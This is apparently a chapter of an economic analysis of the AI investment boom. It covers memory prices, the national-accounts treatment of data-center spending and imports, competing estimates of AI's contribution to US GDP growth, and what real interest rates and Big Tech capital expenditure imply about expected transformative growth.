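The slowdown does not mean that the shortage is ending. *DRAM price gains fall short as supply shrinks up to 50%* (Han, 2026) cites industry sources who expect the leading manufacturers to supply 30 to 50% less DRAM over the next two to three quarters. AI and cloud companies also seem to expect a long shortage, since they are signing supply contracts for three to five years (Han, 2026, *Memory giants lock in up to 70% of capacity under long-term deals*).

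Memory shows how Nordhaus's demand regression can fail. Over the past year, AI companies wanted far more memory at any given price, and factories could not produce it quickly enough, so the price rose to 4.5 times its earlier level. If we treated the year's changes as a response to price, the price elasticity of demand for memory would be about −0.03, as if buyers wanted slightly more memory because it cost more.

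### Why AI gets cheaper while its hardware gets more expensive

The cost of having AI do a task is the price of computation multiplied by the amount of computation the task takes. If computation becomes 50% more expensive, but better software reduces the amount needed by 90%, the task costs 85% less. The price of AI output can therefore fall rapidly during a hardware shortage.

Korinek and McKelvey's estimates for 2024 and 2025, discussed earlier, imply a fall of this kind. By their estimates, spending on computing for AI grew about 2.4-fold a year while quality-adjusted output grew more than 21-fold, so the price of AI output of a given quality, calculated as spending divided by output, fell by nearly 90% a year, though probably by less for simple tasks.

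Cheaper AI output can also make hardware more expensive. If users respond to lower prices by giving AI many more tasks, total demand for computation rises even though each task needs less of it. Chip factories take years to build, so the extra demand raises hardware prices. Taken at face value, the figures for 2024 and 2025 imply a price elasticity of about 1.4. I would not rely on this number, because companies also bought computing power to train new models and to prepare for future demand, and the models became able to do things that nobody could buy before.

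The capital-price test requires the price of all capital, counted in efficiency units, relative to wages, and none of these prices quite measures that. The price of memory matters only to the extent that it changes the price of finished equipment. The consumer index covers household purchases such as smart home assistants, but not servers for data centers. Even a large change in business computer prices would hardly affect the average price of capital. In 2012, computers and peripherals made up only 0.5% of the value of private capital, and at that share a 25% increase in their price would raise the average by about 0.1%.

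The price of AI output bears more directly on the economic question behind the test, because an employer deciding whether to automate a task compares that price with a worker's pay. But it is the price of a service, not of capital. A better model lowers the measured price of capital only if statisticians count the model as an asset and adjust for its quality. The comparison with pay also has to cover the whole job. If AI can draft a contract for ten cents but a lawyer still has to spend an hour checking it, cutting the price to one cent saves almost nothing.

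The memory shortage matters more for how fast the stock of machines can grow. In Nordhaus's model, the economy can always turn output into more machines at the same cost. If memory gets cheaper again once new factories open, the shortage will only have delayed that growth. If memory stays expensive, each dollar of investment will buy less computing power, and growth driven by information capital will be slower than the model predicts.

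## Reading AI data-center spending in the national accounts

The stock of machines can grow only if firms keep buying them. Five American technology companies expected to spend about $755 billion on data centers and other long-lived assets in 2026. This spending is the most visible part of the AI boom in GDP, but it is easy to misread because most of the equipment is imported and because a new machine counts toward GDP even if it is never useful.

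### How a data center enters GDP

GDP adds up spending on final goods and services:

GDP = consumption + investment + government spending + exports − imports

A data center enters first as investment. Carpinelli, Natoli and Taboga (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the US Economy*, estimate the cost of building one for each server rack, a cabinet that holds 72 of Nvidia's AI chips:

| Item | Cost per rack, $ million | Treatment in GDP |
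|---|---|---|
| Server rack | 3.00 | Investment in equipment |
| Building, power, cooling and other systems | 1.39 | Mostly investment in structures |
| Land | 0.12 | Not counted, because a sale of land produces nothing new |

The software that runs on the servers is a third kind of investment, intellectual property. Highfill, Wasshausen and Prunchak (2025), in *Concepts and Challenges of Measuring Production of Artificial Intelligence*, explain the rules with hypothetical transactions. A telephone company that buys an AI customer-service program for $100 adds $100 to investment. If it develops the program itself, with $50 of research and $50 of programming, investment also rises by $100. Statisticians generally value such in-house work at what it cost, so a failed AI model adds as much to GDP as a successful one that cost the same.

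Once the data center is running, its operator sells computing, and the effect on GDP depends on who buys it. A consumer's chatbot subscription counts as consumption, and a foreign company's rental of American servers counts as an export. But when a business uses AI to make something else, GDP counts only the final product. In one of Highfill and colleagues' examples, a software company pays $25 for an AI coding tool and sells a program for $100. The program adds $100 to GDP, with $25 produced by the AI provider and $75 by the software company. If the company would have sold the same program without the tool, AI has changed who earns the $100 but not the total.

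Carpinelli and colleagues expect these services to add about as much to GDP as the construction boom did. At cloud companies' list prices in October 2025, a rack earns $6.6 to $10.1 million a year in rent and costs about $0.2 million a year to run. A fully used data center would therefore pay for itself in about a year, even with some allowance for overheads and discounts.

That estimate is probably too high. It assumes a large share of the computing goes to final users, but nobody has data on the split. Revenue has also grown more slowly than such quick paybacks suggest. The three largest cloud businesses took in about $350 billion over four quarters and were growing by well over 20% a year. Growth of 25% would mean an extra $70 billion in revenue, compared with the roughly $180 billion their owners invested in 2024. Part of that investment replaced old equipment or served the owners' own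 products, but the gap is still large.

Some of the revenue is also investment. When OpenAI rents Amazon's servers to train a model, the rent counts toward GDP as investment in research. Output of computing services can therefore grow quickly before anyone outside the AI industry buys more of them.

### A $100 server with $70 of imported parts

Suppose an American company imports $70 of chips and other parts, assembles a server and sells it to a data center for $100. Investment rises by $100 and imports by $70, so GDP rises by $30, the value the company added. Counting only the investment would overstate the server's contribution to GDP by more than a factor of three.

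If the imported parts sit in a warehouse for a quarter, the accounts record them as inventories until the company uses them.

| Case | Investment in equipment | Inventories | Imports | Effect on GDP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Company imports parts and sells the server in one quarter | +100 | 0 | −70 | +30 |
| Company imports parts and stores them | 0 | +70 | −70 | 0 |
| Company assembles and sells the server next quarter | +100 | −70 | 0 | +30 |
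| Data center imports a complete server | +100 | 0 | −100 | 0 |

GDP is correct in every row, but subtracting imports from equipment investment without counting inventories would give −$70 in the quarter when the parts arrive and +$100 in the next.

The minus sign removes foreign production that investment or inventories already include, so it does not mean that the imports reduced GDP. Kommersant's *Импорт оборудования для ИИ в третьем квартале снизил рост ВВП США* ("Imports of AI equipment lowered US GDP growth in the third quarter", 2026) makes this mistake. It cites analysts who calculated that these imports took about 1.5 percentage points off growth. Without the imports, companies could not have installed or stored the equipment, and the other components of GDP would have been lower by about the same amount.

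The import adjustment can also subtract too much, because American companies design many of the chips that foreign factories make. Suppose $20 of the $70 pays Nvidia for its designs. That $20 is American output, and if the accounts record it as an export of services, GDP should rise by $50. Carpinelli and colleagues warn that some of this income may go unrecorded, which would make the official figures understate what the boom adds to GDP.

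Finally, growth depends on the change in spending. A company that buys one $100 server every year raises GDP by $30 in the first year compared with buying none, but adds nothing to growth after that. To keep adding $30 a year, it would have to buy two servers in the second year and three in the third.

### The size of the boom

Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Oracle do most of the spending. Wachter and Wachter (2026), in *What Investment Data Implies about the AI Transition*, compiled their capital expenditure from company reports and forecasts:

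| Year | Capital expenditure, $ billion | Relative to American GDP |
|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 155 | 0.6% |
| 2024 | 226 | 0.8% |
| 2025 | 381 | 1.2% |
| 2026, forecast | 755 | 2.4% |
| 2027, estimate | 1,090 | 3.4% |

The last row is Wachter and Wachter's own estimate, since none of the companies had issued formal guidance for 2027.

These totals are only a rough guide to American investment in AI. They include data centers in other countries and some spending unrelated to AI. Amazon also owns a huge network of warehouses, so servers and networking equipment made up only about a third of its property and equipment at the end of 2025, according to *The AI Buildout and the Economy* (Soto, Thieu and Allen, 2026). On the other hand, the companies increasingly lease data centers that others have built, and the totals leave out smaller builders. Wachter and Wachter put 2025 spending by five of these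 smaller builders, including Elon Musk's xAI, at $38 billion.

The figures are also not adjusted for inflation. Wachter and Wachter treat them as real quantities because general inflation is small next to a doubling of spending. That was reasonable for 2025, but less so for 2026, when memory cost several times as much as a year earlier. Part of the increase in spending in 2026 therefore reflects higher prices, not more equipment. In *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*, Carollo, Crane and colleagues (2026) find that AI's demand for such inputs, along with higher software prices, has raised overall inflation.

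Comparing capital expenditure directly with GDP growth exaggerates its contribution. The Overshoot calculates that the five companies' spending doubled from 1% of GDP in early 2025 to 2% a year later, apparently accounting for about one point of the 6% growth in nominal GDP. But that point includes imported equipment and foreign data centers. The increase forecast for 2026 as a whole, $374 billion, is about 1.2% of GDP, but if imports make up three-quarters of it, only 0.3 points remain, before subtracting anything built abroad.

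On these forecasts, the boost to growth would shrink in 2027 even though spending would pass $1 trillion, because the increase of $335 billion would be smaller than the previous year's. Economists at Goldman Sachs think the turning point has already arrived, saying that "we are passing the peak impulse from the AI boom" (Lichtenberg, 2026, *A 3.4% GDP print hides a ‘haunted’ housing market*). The "impulse" is the change in spending rather than its level.

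### The dispute over AI's share of growth

The most widely repeated estimate comes from the Harvard economist Jason Furman. He calculated that investment in information processing equipment and software accounted for 92% of GDP growth in the first half of 2025, although it made up only 4% of GDP (Lichtenberg, *Without data centers, GDP growth was 0.1%*, 2025). The rest of GDP grew at an annual rate of 0.1%.

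The arithmetic is correct, but it does not mean that other spending contributed only 8% of growth. GDP was growing at an annual rate of about 1.6%, so the technology category contributed about 1.5 percentage points. According to Carpinelli and colleagues, consumer spending contributed 0.4 points in the first quarter and 1.7 in the second, or about two-thirds of growth on average. The technology and consumer shares add up to more than 150% because imports and other components made negative contributions.

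Such shares are also unstable because GDP growth, the denominator, is small. BEA has since raised its growth estimates for those two quarters from −0.6% and 3.8% to the 0.1% and 4.0% shown in a chart in *U.S. economy grew at rapid 4.3% pace in third quarter* (Brown, 2026). If technology's contribution did not change, the revision alone lowers its share from 92% to about 72%.

S&P Global avoids part of this problem by comparing data-center and other high-tech spending with private domestic demand, which excludes trade, inventories and government. It estimates that this spending accounted for 80% of the growth in that demand in the first half of 2025. The comparison better shows who was buying more, but it does not measure how much the United States produced.

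#### Subtracting the imports

Carpinelli and colleagues subtracted technology imports from technology investment and found that the remainder accounted for around 20% of GDP growth in the first nine months of 2025. However, their rounded quarterly figures average 0.37 percentage points out of 2.5, or about 15%.

They also measured the boom through production, by summing the value added of the industries that make computers, process data and design computer systems. Value added is an industry's output minus what it buys from other firms, so it excludes imports. These industries contributed 0.5 percentage points to growth in the first quarter of 2025 and 0.7 in the second, about 40% of the total. This method counts the services that existing data centers sell as well as new investment, but it also counts ordinary corporate IT work that has little to do with AI.

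Soto and colleagues, economists at the Federal Reserve, use a broader set of investments. They add up the contributions of software, computers, data-center buildings and power facilities, and then subtract net imports of computers and parts. Because households buy some of the imported computers, they count only a fraction of those imports against investment:

fraction counted = capital goods ÷ (capital goods + consumer goods)

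If a country imports $60 billion of capital goods and $40 billion of consumer goods, this method counts 60% of its computer imports. That share is probably too low for the current boom, because households don't buy AI servers. A higher share would make the net contribution smaller.

Axios' *Imports mute AI's boost to GDP* (2026) gives the Federal Reserve economists' figures for two quarters. In the last quarter of 2025, AI-related investment contributed 0.75 points before imports and 0.14 points after them. The 0.73 points for the first quarter of 2026 appear to be net of imports, which subtracted 0.45. Together with the Bank of Italy estimates, this gives five quarters of import-adjusted contributions:

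| Quarter | Contribution to annualized GDP growth after imports, percentage points | Estimate |
|---|---|---|
| First quarter of 2025 | 0.3 | Carpinelli and colleagues |
| Second quarter of 2025 | 0.6 | Carpinelli and colleagues |
| Third quarter of 2025 | 0.2 | Carpinelli and colleagues |
| Fourth quarter of 2025 | 0.14 | Soto and colleagues |
| First quarter of 2026 | 0.73 | Soto and colleagues |

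The average is about 0.4 points. The two teams count different things. The quarterly swings reflect both when equipment was imported and how much firms invested. In early 2025, computer imports grew more than twice as fast as computer investment, so some of the imports probably went into storage.

Economists disagree about what to count as AI spending. *Tracking AI's Contribution to GDP Growth* (Rubinton and Patro, 2026) includes research and development, which Soto and colleagues leave out. Both include all software, most of which firms would have bought without an AI boom. Economists often correct for this by extending the pre-boom trend and counting only the spending above it, but that trend becomes less reliable every year.

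### What would have happened without the boom

Even a perfect accounting of AI's contribution would not show how the economy would have done without it. Workers who build data centers could have built something else, and the boom raises interest rates and electricity prices for everyone. When Furman published the 92% figure, he guessed that without the boom, growth in other sectors might have replaced about half of the growth from AI. In PYMNTS's *AI Now Responsible for a Third of US Economic Growth*, the JPMorgan economist Michael Feroli likewise says that "you can't just take out AI and leave everything else unchanged."

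Furman (2026), in *The AI Boom's Two Engines*, ran a simulation in FRB/US, the Federal Reserve's model of the American economy. He included only the spending on computers, communications equipment and data-center buildings above its 2015–22 trend. This extra spending began in mid-2024 and reached 1.3% of GDP by the third quarter of 2026. Furman assumed that imports supplied 75% of it overall, ranging from about 90% for computers to 10% for construction.

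The buildout raised GDP by only about 0.3% and lowered the unemployment rate by 0.1 percentage points. Import content explains almost all of the difference between 1.3% and 0.3%, since a quarter of 1.3% is about 0.3%. The 0.3% is a total over more than two years, so the buildout added less than 0.15 percentage points to growth a year. Furman's estimate for early 2025 was about ten times as large, but it counted all spending on software and equipment, did not subtract imports and covered only six months.

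The boom also affects GDP through the stock market. When AI companies' shares rise, shareholders feel richer and spend more. Adding this effect doubles Furman's estimate to about 0.6% of GDP. The effect could be even larger. Econbrowser's *An AI Boom Reversal* (2026) cites research by Bigot and Espic, who attribute about half of the growth in American consumption in 2025 to stock market gains. They assume that people spend an extra 2.7 cents for every dollar their shares gain.

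Furman warns that this is only one model, and it leaves out any productivity gains from AI, which would matter most for a singularity. The data do support the idea that the boom displaced other investment. Private investment outside computers, communications equipment and data centers fell from 16.8% of GDP in 2023–24 to 16.1%. That decline is about half the size of the extra AI spending, although some of the decline might have happened anyway.

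### The third quarter of 2026

On October 29, BEA's *GDP (Advance Estimate), 3rd Quarter 2026* (2026) put growth at an annual rate of 3.4%. Four weeks later, BEA's *GDP (Second Estimate) and Corporate Profits, 3rd Quarter 2026* (2026) raised it to 4.3%, mainly because investment and consumer spending were stronger than first estimated. Because 4.3% is an annual rate, output grew by about 1.1% in the quarter itself. Growth over the past year was lower than 4.3%, at about 2.2%, because the previous three quarters were much weaker.

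*US Economic Growth Jumps on Massive AI Investment* (Rainey, 2026) reports that, in the first estimate, investment in computers and related equipment rose at an annual rate of 37.4%, or about 8% in three months. Software investment rose at an annual rate of 9.6%, and total business investment at 12.7%, the fastest since 2020. If investment in computers makes up 1% of GDP, its growth adds a little under 0.4 percentage points to annualized GDP growth before subtracting imports.

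The imports were very large. Lichtenberg reports that trade subtracted 3.3 percentage points from growth in the first estimate, while inventories added 1.6. In Econbrowser's *U.S. GDP grows more in Q3* (2026), the economist James Hamilton concluded that AI investment contributed a lot to growth but that its net effect was more modest. He attributed most of the pickup in growth since the second quarter to inventories.

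After the revision, the economist Menzie Chinn compared the contributions of AI-related investment and imports to GDP growth in Econbrowser's *Accounting for AI Expenditures and Imports, Revised* (2026). Investment in computers and software made a positive contribution, while imports of computers and semiconductors made a negative one of about the same size, so the two nearly canceled out.

Chinn's comparison probably understates the net effect. Software is mostly made in America, so if imports grew by as much as computers and software combined, some of the imported goods must have gone to other uses. Semiconductors also go into cars and phones, and companies may have stored some of them. Kommersant reports that firms were rushing to import equipment before a 15% tariff on polysilicon products, such as the wafers used to make chips, took effect on December 4. Stored chips are added back to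 GDP through inventories, which Chinn's comparison leaves out. It also leaves out data-center construction, which is mostly domestic, although Chinn found that including it through 2025 would not change the overall picture.

The revision shows how closely investment and imports are linked. BEA based its first estimate of investment in information processing equipment mainly on import data, according to Lichtenberg. When better data show that more servers arrived, BEA is likely to raise both investment and imports, which changes GDP very little. Both rose in the second estimate, so the extra 0.9 points of growth came largely from other sources, such as consumer spending and software.

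### Comparison with railways and telecom

Investment booms of this size are rare but have happened before. Wachter and Wachter estimate that the telecom boom of the late 1990s, when companies laid fiber-optic cable across the country, peaked at about 1.5% of GDP. The five technology companies spent 1.2% of GDP in 2025 and are forecast to spend 2.4% in 2026. Furman gets a similar figure of about 2.5%, or $840 billion a year, from American data on data centers, computers and communications equipment. He also cites an estimate by Stijn Van Nieuwerburgh that the buildout will be larger than the construction of the railways.

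The comparison with telecom depends on which spending counts as part of the boom. The 2.5% includes office computers and network equipment that firms would have bought anyway. The spending above trend in Furman's simulation is 1.3%, slightly below the telecom peak. The import share also matters, because two booms of equal size can have very different effects on domestic production if most of the spending in one goes to imports.

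Servers are also less durable than railway track. A railway company could stop laying track and still run trains for decades on the track it already had, but servers lose their value so quickly that part of today's spending will have to continue just to keep capacity constant.

History also gives little support for treating a large investment boom as a sign of a singularity. Railways and telecom networks both changed the economy greatly, but neither led to growth that kept accelerating.

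### Whether the machines raise output elsewhere

Spending on data centers shows that companies expect to earn a return, and economists can try to work out how much growth would justify that spending. But a good return for one company does not require the economy to produce more. A search company might spend $100 billion on AI to avoid losing its customers to a rival's chatbot, and the investment could be profitable even if it only prevented that loss.

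For a singularity to occur, the machines that companies invest in must produce the extra output that pays for the next round of machines. Data-center spending is evidence of the investment but not of the extra output, because for now companies can finance the spending by borrowing or from profits on advertising and online shopping.

The import adjustment matters less when testing for a singularity than when measuring American GDP. A chip made in Taiwan adds to Taiwan's output, and imports and exports cancel out worldwide. If machines were beginning to reproduce themselves, this might show up first in Asian factories. World output is roughly four times American GDP, so the five companies' forecast spending for 2026 is only about 0.6% of it, far below the share in an economy that devotes most of its output to building machines.

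The most useful evidence would come from the industries that buy AI services. Soto and colleagues compare productivity in industries heavily exposed to AI, such as finance and professional services, with that in less exposed ones, such as construction. Productivity has grown faster in the heavily exposed industries, but this was already true before generative AI, and the gap has not clearly widened. They conclude the evidence fits a buildout phase. Carollo and colleagues also find small effects on productivity so far and attribute most of its recent pickup to causes that predate generative AI.

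Highfill and Samuels, in *Early Estimates of the Impact of AI Within BEA's Industry Economic Accounts*, found somewhat more. In their main model, AI raises productivity and lets industries use fewer inputs. The results were less robust when they changed their assumptions about when AI became widespread. This makes the evidence weak, but the method is right and will be more informative with more years of data.

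Economists also need to know who buys the computing. Rapid growth in sales to hospitals, banks and households would be much better evidence than the same growth in sales to AI companies training their next models. Official statistics don't yet separate these sales. Highfill and colleagues note that even BEA's detailed tables have no category devoted solely to AI. They propose a satellite account, a supplementary set of statistics like the one BEA already publishes for the digital economy. Korinek and McKelvey's "AI GDP," which tracks AI production as a separate economy, is an early attempt at something similar. Either would help measure the AI industry, but economists would still have to track where its output goes.

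The clearest test will come when data-center spending stops rising. Its direct contribution to growth will then fall to zero, so any lasting acceleration will have to come from what the machines produce. The telecom boom is a precedent. Investment in networks collapsed after 2000, but productivity kept growing quickly until about 2004. If AI spending levels off and productivity growth returns to its old rate, the boom will have come mostly from building data centers. If productivity growth keeps rising for years afterward, especially in the industries that use AI most, the machines will have begun to raise productivity in the way Nordhaus's model requires.

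## What interest rates and investment plans say about expected growth

The tests so far measure what an economy has already produced, earned or bought. Interest rates and investment plans also depend on what people expect, so they could change years before output does. Long-term government bonds are especially useful because anyone who buys one has to judge what a dollar will be worth to them in ten or thirty years.

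### Why expected growth should raise interest rates

Chow, Halperin and Mazlish (2023), in *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing*, argue that real interest rates, meaning rates after inflation, would rise sharply if investors expected AI to transform the economy. People who expect to be much richer have less reason to save and more reason to borrow, so borrowers have to offer lenders a higher rate. In its simplest form, the relationship is:

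real interest rate = impatience + (aversion to uneven consumption × expected growth)

Impatience is the extra return people want just for waiting a year. Aversion to uneven consumption is the percentage by which an extra dollar loses value to people when they consume 1% more. If it equals 1, someone who consumes twice as much cares half as much about another dollar. With impatience of 1% a year, the formula gives these rates:

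| Expected growth in consumption per person | Real rate if aversion is 1 | Real rate if aversion is 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 3% | 5% |
| 20% | 21% | 41% |

The yield on a ten-year bond depends on average growth over the ten years. Suppose investors are sure that growth will be 2% for eight years and then 20% for two. Average growth is 5.6%, so with an aversion of 1 the yield is 6.6%, compared with 3% if growth stayed at 2%. But if they see only a 10% chance of that acceleration, the yield is about 3.3%, and ordinary economic news can easily cause a rise of 0.3 percentage points.

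Fear of extinction raises real interest rates, as does the expectation of being much richer, because people save less if they may not live to spend their savings. In the formula, a 1% yearly chance of extinction adds about one percentage point to the rate. A jump in real rates could therefore mean that investors expect either a singularity or a catastrophe.

The argument applies only to long-term rates, because over a year or two high real rates tend to slow growth by discouraging spending. Chow and colleagues therefore compared long-term yields on inflation-protected bonds in the United States, Britain, Australia and Canada with later GDP growth. Higher yields preceded faster growth over 10, 15 and 20 years. They found a similar link using inflation forecasts from 89 countries, although some other studies had not found one. The four-country comparison is weak evidence by itself, because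 the longest series begins in 1985 and the 20-year periods overlap heavily. None of these countries has grown by anything close to 20% a year, so the prediction for a singularity depends on the theory.

### Real yields in 2026

The US Treasury sells bonds, known as TIPS, whose payments rise with consumer prices. In July 2026 it sold ten-year TIPS at a yield of 2.44%, the highest at such an auction since 2008, according to Eastmoney's *美国10年期TIPS中标收益率创2008年以来新高* ("US ten-year TIPS auction yield hits highest since 2008", 2026). The yield had risen to 2.91% by December 2 (EconoTimes' *U.S. 10-Year Real Yield Climbs to 2.91%*, 2026).

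With impatience of 1% and an aversion of 1, a yield of 2.9% implies expected growth of 1.9% a year, which is ordinary. The formula is too crude for that number to be exact, but if investors were confident of 20% growth within a few years, the yield would be far higher.

The recent rise is harder to interpret. Chinn (2026), in *Is It Real?*, found that most of the increase in ten-year yields between February and September 2026 came from real yields, not compensation for inflation. Real yields can also rise quickly for reasons unrelated to a reassessment of AI. EconoTimes' *U.S. Real Treasury Yield Reaches 2.92%, Setting a Benchmark for Bitcoin* (2026) shows an increase of 0.29 percentage points between November 6 and November 16, about the same as the increase produced by a 10% chance of an acceleration in the example.

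Public debt is an obvious rival explanation, since a government that borrows more has to attract more savers. Christensen and Rudebusch (2026), in *Can Fiscal, AI, or Monetary News Explain the Rise in r∗?*, cite an estimate that long-term real rates rise by about 0.25 points when the projected deficit grows by 1% of GDP. They tried to explain why the natural rate, the real short-term rate that would prevail once temporary disturbances had passed, has risen by about one point since 2020. Using four estimates based on bond prices, they added up the changes in the three days around each relevant event through September 2025:

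| Type of news | Total change in the natural rate, percentage points |
|---|---|
| 52 events affecting the federal budget | +0.18 on average |
| 26 dates of major AI model releases | −0.23 to −0.35 |
| Meetings of the Federal Reserve's policy committee | Slightly negative |

None of these explains much of the rise, which Christensen and Rudebusch call a puzzle. However, investors may revise their views on public debt gradually rather than around particular votes. The AI dates also leave out days when technology companies announce investment plans. Those plans could raise interest rates through heavier borrowing, even if nobody expected the economy to grow much faster.

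Central bankers disagree about whether AI should raise or lower interest rates. Federal Reserve governor Michael Barr expects AI to increase investment and reduce saving, which would raise the natural rate. Kevin Warsh, who chairs the Federal Reserve, argues that AI lowers costs and inflation, which would let the central bank keep rates lower. The Overshoot draws nearly the opposite lesson from the 1990s, when higher returns on investment may have required higher real rates even as inflation fell. If the Federal Reserve followed Warsh's reasoning, it could hold down real yields for a time even as investors came to expect faster growth.

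### Nordhaus's opposite prediction

Nordhaus's own model contradicts his remark in the 2017 revision that real interest rates and the return on capital fall to zero as growth accelerates. If the remark were right, falling real rates would be a sign of an approaching singularity, and the test would have to work in reverse.

In any competitive economy, capital's share of income equals the return on capital before depreciation, multiplied by the capital-output ratio. In Nordhaus's model, each unit of capital produces more and more output, so the capital-output ratio falls. Because capital's share rises toward 100% at the same time, the return has to rise.

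The earlier example of his model shows by how much. In that example, machine quality improves by 10% a year, labor is constant, and people invest a fifth of output in machines that never wear out.

| Capital's share | Output growth | Growth in number of machines | Yearly output per $100 of machines | Return on capital |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 5.2% | 3% | $15 | 6% |
| 80% | 20% | 15% | $75 | 60% |

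If newer machines made old ones lose 10% of their value a year, the return would be ten percentage points lower but would still rise steeply. A return of 60% is well above the 21% that the savers' formula gives for the same growth, because Nordhaus holds the saving rate fixed. Real savers who could earn 60% would probably save more, and the economy would accelerate sooner.

The mistake seems to come from John Maynard Keynes, whom Nordhaus quotes at this point. Keynes imagined that people would accumulate so much capital that it was no longer scarce and earned almost nothing. Nordhaus explains that this outcome requires an elasticity of substitution below one, and that capital's share of income then also falls to zero. For the singularity case, he reversed Keynes's conclusion about the share but kept the conclusion that capital earns almost nothing. With this mistake corrected, his model implies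 that real rates should rise, as Chow and colleagues say.

### The productivity boom that would justify the investment

Technology companies' investments reflect their expectations. Wachter and Wachter ask how much more productive AI would have to become for the five largest companies to break even on their spending.

Their model divides the economy into an AI sector and everything else. Each produces according to

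output = productivity^(2/3) × capital^(1/3)

A company keeps adding capital until the last dollar's worth earns just enough to cover depreciation and the return its investors require. For AI, Wachter and Wachter assume depreciation of 25% a year and a required return of 15% a year. Under these rules, the amount of capital a company wants is proportional to productivity, so if productivity doubles, the company wants twice as many data centers.

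The five companies invested $155 billion in 2022. If that only replaced worn-out equipment, they owned about $620 billion of capital. From 2024 to 2027, their actual and projected investment adds up to $2,452 billion. A 2.7-fold rise in productivity would account for it as follows:

- about $155 billion to replace old equipment in the first year
- about $1,050 billion to expand the stock from $620 billion to $1,670 billion
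- about $1,250 billion to replace equipment in the larger stock over the next three years

The result depends partly on Wachter and Wachter's own estimate of spending in 2027. If spending that year only matched the 2026 forecast, the implied increase in productivity would be 2.4-fold.

Even a 2.7-fold increase has a modest effect on GDP, because the AI sector starts at about 3% of output. Wachter and Wachter therefore consider further booms of the same size in 2029 and 2030, each with a probability of 50%:

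| Scenario | Further booms | Probability | Total GDP growth from AI by 2030 | Yearly average over seven years | AI's share of output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moderate | 0 | 25% | 5% | 0.8% | 8% |
| Transformative | 1 | 50% | 20% | 2.6% | 19% |
| Singularity | 2 | 25% | 58% | 6.8% | 39% |

The yearly averages are compound rates calculated from the totals, and ordinary growth in the rest of the economy would add to them. Even the scenario that Wachter and Wachter call a singularity falls far short of lasting growth of 20% a year.

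The size of the boom comes from investment data, but Wachter and Wachter chose the 50% probabilities because a coin toss is the most uncertain case. The 25% chance of their singularity scenario is therefore an assumption, not a forecast by the companies or the market.

For the years after 2030, they infer the yearly probability of another 2.7-fold boom from share prices. American stocks pay dividends of about 1% of their price. If investors require a real return of 8%, dividends have to grow by about 7% a year to provide the rest. A 4% yearly chance of such a boom gives that growth rate on average. This probability is sensitive to the required return, which nobody can observe. If investors required only 6%, the implied growth would be 5% and the probability about 3%.

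The investment may also be a mistake. Telecom companies built far more network capacity than customers needed in the late 1990s. The same calculation applied to them would have implied a productivity boom, which did not arrive in time to pay for their networks. Companies may also overinvest because each hopes to win the whole market. Wachter and Wachter repeat the calculation for each company as if it expected to be the only survivor, and still find increases from 2-fold for Amazon to 6-fold for Oracle. This shows that the companies are betting on large gains, but not whether they are right to do so.

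#### Why rates might stay low anyway

The same model shows how investors could expect fast growth without real rates rising much. In the limit where AI makes up the whole economy, the chance of further booms adds about 3.7 percentage points to expected yearly growth. Under the simple formula with an aversion of 1, the real rate would rise by the same amount. In Wachter and Wachter's calculation, which treats dislike of risk separately, it rises by only about half a percentage point when investors are moderately risk-averse.

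The difference comes from uncertainty, because the extra growth arrives in rare jumps, with a 4% chance each year. Safe bonds are most valuable to investors in years without a boom, and demand for that protection holds the yield down. Stocks do best during a boom, when people need the money least, so investors require a higher return on them.

Faster growth could also make government debt safer. Wachter and Wachter calculate that an extra two points of growth would, over 30 years, reduce American public debt to 65% of GDP from the roughly 120% it would otherwise be. Investors would then accept a lower yield on Treasury bonds, which might offset 0.2 to 0.4 points of the rise in the underlying rate. Today's moderate yields are therefore good evidence that investors are not confident of a singularity soon, but much weaker evidence that they give it no chance.

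### How bonds react to new AI models

If better AI made investors expect faster growth, real yields should rise when AI companies release impressive models. Andrews and Farboodi (2026) found the opposite in *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?*, which covers 30 release dates between November 2022 and December 2025 for models from OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and xAI. Yields on long-term Treasury bonds, including TIPS, fell around these dates, by more than 0.1 percentage points at some maturities, and stayed lower for about six weeks.

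To check whether the fall in yields was chance, they drew 5,000 sets of random dates, with the same number in each year as the real releases. After a correction for testing many bonds, the fall was statistically significant within 15 trading days of a release (p = 0.04) but not within 30 (p = 0.13). They also split the releases by how forecasts changed on Metaculus, a site where people predict future events. The fall came mainly from the 17 releases around which forecasters began to expect general AI sooner. Yields did not change significantly around the other 13.

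The finding holds up under several checks, including removing any one release, but it is puzzling. Neither the S&P 500 nor Nvidia's share price moved unusually around the same dates, although one would expect important news about AI to affect Nvidia at least as much as government bonds. The implied changes in beliefs are also implausibly large. A simple model with an aversion of 2 implies that each release lowered expected consumption growth by 0.049 points a year, or about 1.5 points over all 30 releases.

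The results also depend on which AI models are included. In *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* (2025), Daniel Björkegren added open models, which anyone can download and modify, and found that long-term yields moved in opposite directions after open and closed releases. The total effect of AI news on yields may therefore be smaller than the original sample suggests.

#### Gains that go to a few

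Yields can fall even when investors expect faster growth. Suppose a tenth of households own most AI shares and expect to triple their consumption, while everyone else expects to lose a tenth of theirs. If all households consume the same amount today, total consumption is expected to rise by 11%. But the households that expect losses will save more, and if they are the main buyers of safe bonds, yields will fall. Andrews and Farboodi cite a model by Caleb Maresca that works this way. In another model, by Ricardo Caballero, yields fall because the winners are rich households, which save a large part of their gains.

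Both explanations are a serious problem for the interest-rate test, because most income would go to the owners of capital in a singularity driven by machines replacing labor. Chow and colleagues' argument applies to people who expect to be richer, and many people might not expect that.

#### Catastrophes and new goods

Yields would also fall if new models made investors less afraid of extinction, but this can't fully explain the fall, because long-term ordinary Treasury bonds gained more than TIPS around the releases. Both kinds of bond would be worthless after extinction, so a change in its probability alone should change their prices by the same proportion.

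Fear of AI can raise or lower real interest rates, depending on what investors are afraid of. Fear of extinction can raise them. But if investors feared a disaster that people would survive, in which AI might destroy many people's incomes while the government kept paying its debts, safe bonds would become more valuable and their yields would fall.

Marginal Revolution's *Will transformative AI raise interest rates?* (2025) raises a further objection, that economic growth can bring goods nobody can buy today as well as more of today's goods. If growth only meant more of today's goods, each extra dollar would matter less to people as they got richer. But someone who expected an effective but expensive treatment for aging in 20 years might save more for it, even while expecting to be rich.

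#### Whether the market knows

In January 2023, Chow, Halperin and Mazlish first argued that low 30- to 50-year real interest rates meant either that transformative AI was unlikely in that time or that markets were badly wrong. Real rates have risen since, but anyone who expects a singularity within a decade still faces the same choice.

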